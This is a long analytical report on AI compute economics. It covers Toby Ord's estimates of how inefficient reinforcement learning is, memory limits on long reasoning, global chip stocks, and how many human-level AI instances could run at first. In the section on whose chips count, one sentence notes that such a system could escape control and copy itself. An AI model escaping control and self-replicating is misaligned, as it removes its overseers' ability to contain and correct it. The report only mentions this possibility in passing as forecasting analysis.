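Pre-training gives the model feedback on every token, but reinforcement learning may give it only one verdict on a whole attempt. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures this feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. A token of text can provide up to 16 bits early in pre-training, but only about 3 for most of the run, because by then the model can partly guess what comes next. A verdict of right or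 wrong provides at most one bit, however long the attempt was.

Attempts have become very long. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and a later version used 23,000. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens for each software task that takes a person about an hour and a half.

The table shows how this affects the cost of feedback for a 100-billion-parameter model that solves half of its tasks.

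| Source of feedback | FLOP per bit | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 3 bits per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Attempt of 1,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 |
| Attempt of 10,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 40,000 |
| Attempt of 1 million tokens | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 4 million |

A task ten times as long takes ten times as much compute for each bit of information from the verdict. Harder tasks can raise this further. If the model succeeds only once in 100 attempts, the verdict is rarely a surprise and carries about 0.08 bits on average, so each bit takes about 12 times as much compute as it would if the model succeeded half the time. These figures are this report's own calculations and leave out the compute used by attention.

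These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A checker that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt succeeded, but not the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, the online version of a later paper by Ord, pointed out that o3 improved on its predecessors by far more than its tiny share of information from reinforcement learning would suggest.

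Ord guesses that the shortage of information makes the learning narrow rather than shallow. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of this narrowness when they trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Human-level AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so if skills transfer this unreliably, a developer may have to pay for separate training in many professions.

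### Ord's million-fold estimate

In the later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the cost from test scores instead of bits:

1. Using 100 times as much inference compute often raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI's o1 did this on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and Ord finds similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on a set of visual puzzles.
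2. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. A chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four OOMs, which fits.
3. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain.
4. Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, imply that 100 times the pre-training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute.
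5. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. A step of that size would thus take three OOMs of inference or six OOMs of reinforcement learning, which is a million-fold increase.

On these figures, scaling up reinforcement learning by one OOM helps only as much as scaling up pre-training by a third of an OOM. It was still an efficient use of compute at first because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

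The table uses the same figures to show how the net saving in training compute changes. It starts from a tenfold gain at 1% and multiplies the gain by 2.15 (a third of an OOM) for each further OOM of reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Gain, as a multiple of pre-training compute | Net saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 20 |
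| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 100 | 215 | 2 |

All figures are this report's own calculations. The claim that reasoning lowers the training requirement largely holds until reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training. Beyond that point, more reinforcement learning on the same base model reduces the saving, and most of the saving is gone when reinforcement learning uses 100 times the pre-training compute. Some of the gain also comes from the model thinking for longer, so users still have to pay for the extra tokens.

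Ord estimated in November 2025 that the compute used for reinforcement learning had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Repeating that growth would multiply the total by roughly a million. He calculated that xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, would have to replace every chip with five data centres the size of its existing one and run them on five years of the world's electricity production. He expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, and further gains to require far more total compute.

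### How well the estimate holds up

The second premise is the weakest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimates his slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. It also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord found a later version with relative numbers that confirms his reading. Ord's other checks are less independent than they look. He says the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 fits his pattern, but this assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, and the models may differ in other ways too.

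Better methods can also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI points to a study in which a method called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the standard method that Cheng and colleagues also used. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the budget, so the curves for o1 and o3 may reflect an early, inefficient version. If the slope doubled, reinforcement learning would be as effective per OOM as inference, and the million-fold increase would shrink to a thousand-fold one (own arithmetic). However, the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

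No study comes close to testing a trend over six OOMs. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, the ScaleRL researchers fitted curves to the first quarter of their training compute and predicted the rest, which extends the trend only fourfold. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable predictions over two OOMs, but for systems other than language models. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of their predictions varied with the training problems and the kind of test. Ord's estimate could also be too optimistic, because the ScaleRL curves rise quickly and then level off, and on such a curve even a million-fold increase in compute might not produce the gain.

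The information argument does not explain the slope. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* noted that if reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient at every scale, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope. A shallower slope requires efficiency to fall as training continues. This would happen if the model's attempts got longer, and Ord calculated the effect in a reply. DeepSeek-R1's attempts grew roughly linearly, from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is half what it would be if attempts stayed the same length.

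This explains a factor of two between reinforcement learning and pre-training, but Ord's estimate is a factor of three. The commenter guessed that the factor is 1.5 to 2, partly because developers can write more and better training problems as compute becomes the larger expense. Matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (own arithmetic). This range is a guess, but it is a better basis for a forecast than Ord's estimate because it rests on a mechanism as well as a chart.

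The million-fold figure also assumes that pre-training doesn't grow. By the cost-minimising rule in the previous section, a developer who can increase both should give reinforcement learning 25% of the training compute on Ord's figures, or 33% to 40% on the commenter's (own arithmetic). If both then grow tenfold, the developer gets the full benefit of the extra pre-training, plus some from the extra reinforcement learning. The poor returns to reinforcement learning slow progress only once pre-training can't grow, for example because text runs out. Another commenter expected that to happen at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

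Another reply is that Ord undervalues reinforcement learning because it lets models do things that no amount of inference could achieve before. Ord accepts this but argues, and Epoch AI largely agrees, that the new abilities mostly depend on longer chains of thought. Progress through reinforcement learning therefore tends to produce systems that are expensive to run, whichever estimate of the slope is right.

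### GPT-5 and the share of reinforcement learning

Developers publish little about how they divide their training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later stages. After the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training, which cuts the total by a factor of 9.2 (own arithmetic).

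GPT-5 is the most prominent example. OpenAI had used about ten times as much pre-training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models predicted. Pre-training still worked, but other ways to improve models had become cheaper. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the hundredfold growth between generations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI instead applied as much reinforcement learning as it could to a smaller model, which let GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding with less training compute.

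OpenAI could presumably have done even better by giving GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't because it would have taken too long. Each attempt costs more with a larger model, the methods needed a lot of testing, and good training problems were scarce. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A forecast based on final runs alone can therefore underestimate the compute needed to develop human-level AI.

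Compute for the later stages of training could grow at little extra cost only for a short time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to parity in eight months (own arithmetic). xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached parity. In November 2025, Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

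Two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can't fully replace pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), small models with a fixed total budget did best when most of it went to pre-training, and a larger share for reinforcement learning helped only once the starting model was strong enough. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pre-training the largest share. In its model, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls.

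Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is because much of the training makes good strategies more frequent, which saves the user from sampling repeatedly but adds few new abilities. They compared a model's strategies before and after reinforcement learning, and 87% of the later answers followed a strategy that had already appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained model solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. There were exceptions, such as a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

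### Using long reasoning to train the next model

Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data. Ord calls this inference-during-training in an essay for Forethought. A model might reason at length about thousands of mathematical problems, and a program would then keep only the correct proofs to train the model's successor. For essays, the model could write many drafts, revise them and keep the best. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and the successor may then need less reasoning for each task.

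Repeating this process is called iterated amplification and distillation. In each round, extra inference compute amplifies the model's performance, and distillation trains the next model to produce the better results directly.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its network took a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. In each round of training, the system played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move it used the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. This search chose better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network guided the search in the next round.

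After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Its final rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each one lost. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

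This gives the network much more feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it receives a target for every move as well as a result for every game. It could also increase the number of human-level instances, because a network that plays at professional level without search needs only a tiny fraction of the full system's inference compute. But search still added 2,130 Elo points at the end of training (own arithmetic), so distillation had captured only part of its benefit.

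For language models, the loop could work best where a computer can check the answers, as in formal mathematics and much of programming. Elsewhere, it may work only if the checker is good enough. With the imperfect checker in the previous section's example, about ten of every eleven accepted answers were wrong, so a successor trained on them would learn mostly mistakes. In Go, bad judgements could be corrected using the result of each game, but a model that grades its own essays may pass on to its successor any flaw it can't recognise.

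Some reasoning may also be hard to distill because it needs more sequential steps than a model can do within one token, and Epoch AI sees little sign that more reinforcement learning raises that limit. Ord adds that each new model might need many more parameters, that progress might level off early, and that the engineering might take years. The loop's speed also depends on how quickly results arrive. A game of Go between two programs ends quickly, but a developer training a model on month-long projects may have to wait a month to learn whether an attempt succeeded.

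## The compute available for running instances

The formula 3D/t counts only the training cluster. A more realistic estimate starts from all the world's chips and works through a chain of factors:

- Instances = operational chips in the world × the developer's share × the fraction free to run instances × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per instance

Data on existing hardware give at least rough values for everything except the last factor.

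### The world's chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure doesn't include memory.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many of these the five largest frontier developers used for all purposes.

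| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure that frontier laboratories used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025 covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. With Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and other workloads. The OpenAI estimate is one of the more reliable, because the company published the electrical power of its data centres, which Epoch AI used to estimate its number of chips. The estimates for Google and Meta depend on a guess about how much of the parent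 company's hardware goes to frontier AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so "the developer's own chips" means the chips it has under contract.

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve its products. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, gives a similar split in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, with roughly 60% going to research and development. Most research and development compute goes to experiments, so the cluster for one final training run may be only a small part of the developer's compute. A developer could run more instances than 3D/t predicts if it paused its other work, or far fewer if it gave them only the chips that its customers and researchers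 could spare. Heim also notes that customer demand peaks when people are awake, so instances doing background work might use the same chips at night.

### Why long reasoning fills the memory

To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters and each user's key-value cache from memory. The cache stores the results of processing the earlier text, so the model does not have to process that text again for every new token. Many users can share the parameters, but users with different texts have different caches, which the chip must read separately. Each cache grows as its text gets longer.

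Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters (32 billion active), running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip has 186 GB of fast memory and can read 8,000 GB per second. Each chip's share of the parameters takes up 7 GB, which leaves 179 GB for caches, which use about 35 kilobytes per token of text.

| Stored text per user (tokens) | Cache per user | Users who fit on one chip | Tokens per second per chip |
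|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 640 | 27,500 |
| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 40 | 1,720 |
| 256,000 | 9.0 GB | 20 | 860 |

When the memory is full, the chip must read all 186 GB to give every user one more token, which takes 23 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets 43 tokens per second, however long the text is. If each user's text is 16 times as long, the chip can serve only a sixteenth as many users, so its total output also falls to a sixteenth. I calculated these figures from Epoch AI's specifications.

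A calculation from FLOP alone would miss this memory limit. The chip's peak speed is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and each token takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP by the 2P formula, which gives 156,000 tokens per second regardless of how much text is stored. With 128,000 tokens stored, that is 90 times what the memory allows.

Real chips perform even worse. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share the same design. The chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, the 40 users get 12 tokens per second each, and the chip produces about 480 tokens per second in total. Even an estimate that assumed only 10% of peak arithmetic speed would be about 30 times too high (own arithmetic).

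A system that writes 128,000 tokens of reasoning from scratch fills this cache only at the end. On average it stores about half that amount, so roughly twice as many copies could run at once if they were at different stages. Agents that regularly replace their earlier text with a summary also keep the cache smaller.

Contexts of this length are already common. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed 393 coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. In the runs with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. An eight-chip Nvidia B300 server kept about 43 million tokens in fast memory while it handled 384 sessions, or 48 per chip. The older B200 kept only 22 million. The B300 has just 50% more memory, but the model's parameters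 take the same space on both chips, so all the additional memory can hold cached tokens.

Epoch AI also estimated the total output of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Running Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. This falls to 6 billion per second with 25,000 tokens of input, and to 500 million with 128,000.

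The lowest figure is probably an underestimate for agents. Epoch AI assumed that the model processes all of the input from scratch for each request, which takes a lot of arithmetic as well as memory. But the sessions in *AgentX* could reuse over 95% of their input from the cache.

Better designs can also reduce the memory and time needed to process long texts. Kimi K2.6 already compresses its cache, and some layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 store a fixed amount of data however long the text is. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the wait for the first token grows with the square of the text's length in two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The first human-level system may therefore need much less memory per token of text than the example suggests, although it may also have many more parameters.

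### Fast copies or many copies

A chip's owner can also choose how many copies share it. A chip produces the most tokens in total when it serves many users at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*. Each user then waits longer for every token, because the chip has more caches to read. The table continues the example with 128,000 tokens of stored text and the corrected speeds.

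| Copies per chip | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 172 |
| 10 | 38 | 376 |
| 40 | 12 | 484 |

By our own calculation, running two copies per chip instead of 40 makes each copy seven times as fast but reduces total output, and therefore the number of human-level instances, by almost two thirds.

The best speed setting depends on how soon the output is needed. Epoch AI assumes that people expect at least 35 tokens per second. Quilici and colleagues note that very long-running agents can use slower settings that get the most out of the hardware. A human-level system working overnight on a research problem could run at 12 tokens per second, close to the 10 assumed earlier for a person. But if it needs 100 times as many tokens as a person and has to write them in sequence, it would take about 12 times as long as the person even at 86 tokens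 per second (own arithmetic).

Adding copies doesn't speed up a single chain of tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it. A chain of 10 million tokens takes 32 hours at 86 tokens per second and nearly ten days at 12. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence, n copies need at least s + (1 − s)/n of the time one copy needs. When a tenth of the job is sequential, a thousand copies finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies at most ten times as fast (own arithmetic).

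Spreading a single copy over more chips makes it faster, up to a point, because the chips can read different parts of the model at the same time. But in the example, the 5-millisecond delay per token would remain and limit a copy to 200 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

Speculative decoding can raise this limit. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed when memory is the bottleneck and raises total throughput, including input processing, by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Faster chips would help too. Both methods improve a single copy, and a developer can't get these improvements by buying more of the same hardware.

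### How quickly capacity grows

Because long reasoning depends heavily on memory, growth in FLOP can also be a poor guide to growth in the capacity for it. In Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

The larger figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Li applied it to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and up to the same quarter of 2026, and estimated with 90% probability that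 capacity grew by a factor of 4.2 to 5.1. Most of the difference from the FLOP figure came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which supplied about 73% of the capacity measured by the index but only half of the peak compute.

The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. In a check with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged, but software often suits some chips better than others.

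Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the previous generation's H200, but Epoch AI expects the next generation to have only 2.2 times the GB300's. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity.

Ordinary compute also seems likely to grow more slowly than in the recent past. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two rates are compatible because the second covers 2023, when sales surged and the stock was still small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth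 in the stock will settle at about the same rate. At that rate, the stock would grow about 16-fold over three years, compared with 36-fold at the older rate (own arithmetic).

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the total. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, because the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, while newer chips provide more compute for the money.

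Leading developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's total forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which two of them start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

### The shortage

A developer with a human-level system would also compete for chips with everyone who wants to use ordinary AI. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is based on the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers combined.

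The current level of demand is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimated it at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as Apple and Meta do. This measures how much engineers might want to use rather than how much they use now. If both growth rates continued, demand would exceed the 6 billion tokens per second available for medium-length requests in about five months under the high estimate, or three years under the low one (own arithmetic). The token counts also combine small and large models, so demand for large models may be growing more slowly.

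AI companies' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. In March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic tightened limits at peak hours. Heim thinks companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access, though he expects prices to rise eventually. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still couldn't meet all the demand.

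Money alone can't end the shortage quickly. Heim explains that the chip manufacturer TSMC can't risk building a factory that might stand partly empty, that the few companies able to build memory factories have no free capacity, and that gas turbine makers are reluctant to expand after a decade without growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) likewise concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If so, a developer that suddenly needs far more compute has to get most of it from other users.

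### Whose chips count

The BlueDot Impact participants (see the earlier comparison of their five methods) assumed that the first human-level instances would run on no more hardware than the training run had used. They reasoned that rival companies would be competing for the same chips, and that a government that built such a system would probably not let it run on outside computers.

A critic replied that the first reason leads to the opposite conclusion. If a company can turn rented chips into the work of skilled professionals, it can outbid everyone who uses the chips for something less valuable, then spend the income on more chips. If two companies have human-level AI, they will bid against each other, but the chips will run human-level AI whichever company wins. On this view, the developer's own hardware limits the number of instances for a few months at most, after which most of the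 world's compute runs human-level instances.

The table's figures for the trillion-parameter model are based on December 2025 hardware and 128,000 tokens of stored text, with 40 copies on each chip.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Instances at 10 tokens per second | Instances at 1,000 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for serving products | 0.87 million | 18 million | 18,000 |
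| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.74 million | 36 million | 36,000 |
| All operational AI chips | 16 million | 330 million | 330,000 |

These figures are this report's own calculations. The model is not human-level, and the conversion treats all chips as GB200s, which overstates the performance of older ones. Counting all the world's chips instead of only those that serve one company's products raises the number 18-fold, much less than the thousandfold difference between the last two columns.

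The number of tokens an instance needs also affects who is right, because it determines whether the developer could afford to outbid others for chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second. That is at most $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent, or about $13 for a chip like the GB200. At that price, an instance that needs 100 times as many tokens as a person costs about $28 an hour, so its owner could profitably replace a professional who costs $50 an hour. An instance that needs 1,000 times as many tokens costs about $280 an hour and is worth running only for exceptionally valuable work (own arithmetic). As more instances compete for chips, the price of chips would rise and the value of each additional instance's work would fall, so human-level AI might never displace the least replaceable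 existing uses of chips.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that acquiring more compute would take time, because cloud providers have already contracted much of their capacity to other customers and the developer must first persuade people to buy the system's work. By the time the developer could outbid all other buyers, AI would already have transformed the economy. Counting only the developer's own hardware is reasonable for estimating how many instances can run before its first large purchase of compute.

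Recent events suggest that this period could be short. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from about $3 billion to nearly $10 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026, though some of the increase reflects higher prices. It also obtained an entire data centre from a direct competitor, so existing users sometimes give up their chips for enough money. A developer whose product could do nearly any professional's job would presumably have at least as much to spend as Anthropic.

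Security rules could keep human-level AI on the developer's own chips for longer, depending on how strict they are. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States. A rule that kept the system in the United States would exclude about 28% of that compute, while one that restricted it to a few guarded sites would exclude nearly all of it. Companies already let Microsoft and Amazon run their models for customers, so they would have to become much more cautious to keep the system on their own chips.

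Such rules also might not stop human-level AI from spreading without the developer's consent. The critic noted that someone could steal or leak the model, a competitor could build another, or the system could escape control and copy itself. The participants replied that a barely human-level system would be less likely to escape than a more capable one, and that rival projects would probably only double or triple the total. That reply is persuasive for the first few months, but less so once many companies can build such systems.

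Shortages of power and new chips partly support the narrower count, because they keep the developer from expanding through new data centres. But existing chips already have power and would keep running even if a war over Taiwan stopped production of new ones, so a determined buyer could still take them over from other users.

The dispute will also matter less if human-level AI arrives late. At the end of 2025, the world had about nine times as much operational AI compute as OpenAI. If two developers together hold 80% of the world's compute by the time human-level AI arrives, as in Epoch AI's example, and split it evenly, each would have about 40%. Counting the whole world's chips would then give only two and a half times as many instances as counting one developer's (own arithmetic).

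## Whether the first human-level systems will be few, and for how long

In most published estimates, the available hardware could run at least hundreds of thousands of human-level instances. Those estimates generally assume that AI needs no more tokens than a person. If the first human-level system has to reason at much greater length, there may be only a few thousand instances of it. The argument runs as follows:

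1. Extra inference compute can raise a model to human level before extra training does.
2. Developers will use that inference compute as soon as it works.
3. Each human-level instance will then take far more compute than the older estimates assumed.
4. Compute will be scarce at that point, so developers can't make up the difference with more chips.
5. The number of instances at arrival will therefore be small.

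Ryan Greenblatt gave a numerical estimate of this at the end of 2024 in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Toby Ord published a similar argument in early 2025.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt imagines that the first AI to match top human experts at work such as research and development arrives in about three years and costs ten times as much as the experts do. He then works out how many a leading company could afford to run:

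1. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour.
2. Spending grows about threefold a year, so in three years it reaches $15 million an hour.
3. If an expert costs $300 an hour, that sum would pay 50,000 experts.
4. The AI costs ten times as much, so the same sum runs the equivalent of 5,000 experts.
5. The AI can work around the clock, about four times as many hours a week as a person, which makes 20,000 human equivalents.

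The factor of four comes from including nights and weekends, which the estimates in earlier sections leave out, so the comparable figure is 5,000. The calculation also uses the company's entire compute budget, leaving nothing for training or existing customers. On the other hand, a system that only had to match ordinary professionals, rather than top experts, might need less compute.

Greenblatt's forecast of spending has held up well so far. Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $4.6 million an hour. If it keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass $15 million an hour in mid-2027. The table repeats his calculation with both budgets and a range of costs, keeping the factor of four.

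| Cost of AI relative to an expert | Cost of an expert-hour of AI work | Instances at $4.6 million an hour | Instances at $15 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $30 | 610,000 | 2 million |
| 1 | $300 | 61,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | $3,000 | 6,100 | 20,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | 610 | 2,000 |

The figures are this report's own calculations, except for Greenblatt's 20,000. The result varies about threefold with the choice of budget and a thousandfold with the choice of cost. Greenblatt assumes the factor of ten, without deriving it, to illustrate what would follow.

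A tenfold premium would require considerably more computation than agents usually get today. In the previous section's example of a trillion-parameter model on rented chips, an instance that needed 100 times as many tokens as a person cost about $28 an hour. To cost $3,000 an hour, it would need about 10,000 times as many, or 3 billion tokens for each eight-hour day of expert work (own arithmetic). That is 30 times the largest token budget that McFadyen and colleagues gave an agent for a whole simulated attack on a network. A larger model would reach the same cost with fewer tokens, so a tenfold premium is possible.

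### Ord's version

In his essay for Forethought, Ord starts from the training cluster instead of a budget. He points out that if a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, rather than by training a better model, the developer can run the system on only 1% as many tasks at once. Amodei's millions of copies would become tens of thousands.

The 1% figure assumes that the better-trained model would take no more compute to run. Ord's own rule of thumb is that 100 times the inference compute has about the same effect as 25 times the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 25 times the compute has five times the parameters, so each of its tokens takes five times the compute. On the same chips, the model that reasons for longer could do 5% as many tasks as the larger model. But training the larger model in the same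 time would have taken 25 times as many chips. If each model runs on the cluster that trained it, the model that reasons for longer can do 0.2% as many tasks as the larger one (own arithmetic).

Under the older pattern of scaling, Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour, so that their developers could spend the profits on chips for more copies. But each additional OOM of inference may raise the running cost by up to an OOM. Human-level AI might therefore initially cost more than the people it could replace. During that period, researchers could study such systems, and developers could demonstrate them to world leaders, before the technology had transformed society.

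During that period, even fewer instances could be running than the hardware allows. Few customers would pay ten times an expert's fee for the same work, unless they couldn't hire the expert or needed the result sooner than any person could deliver it.

### Whether reasoning will carry AI to human level

Extra inference compute can replace one or two orders of magnitude of training compute on tasks that reward methodical thought, but human-level AI must be able to do nearly all cognitive work. The number of human-level systems when they first arrive therefore depends on which tasks AI learns last. If the last tasks are long and methodical, such as proving theorems, a developer may reach human level early by paying for very long reasoning, and there will be few instances. If the last tasks are ones where reasoning helps little, such as judging what will persuade a client, the developer will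 have to train a better model. That model may need only modest reasoning for everything else, and the number will be closer to the older estimates.

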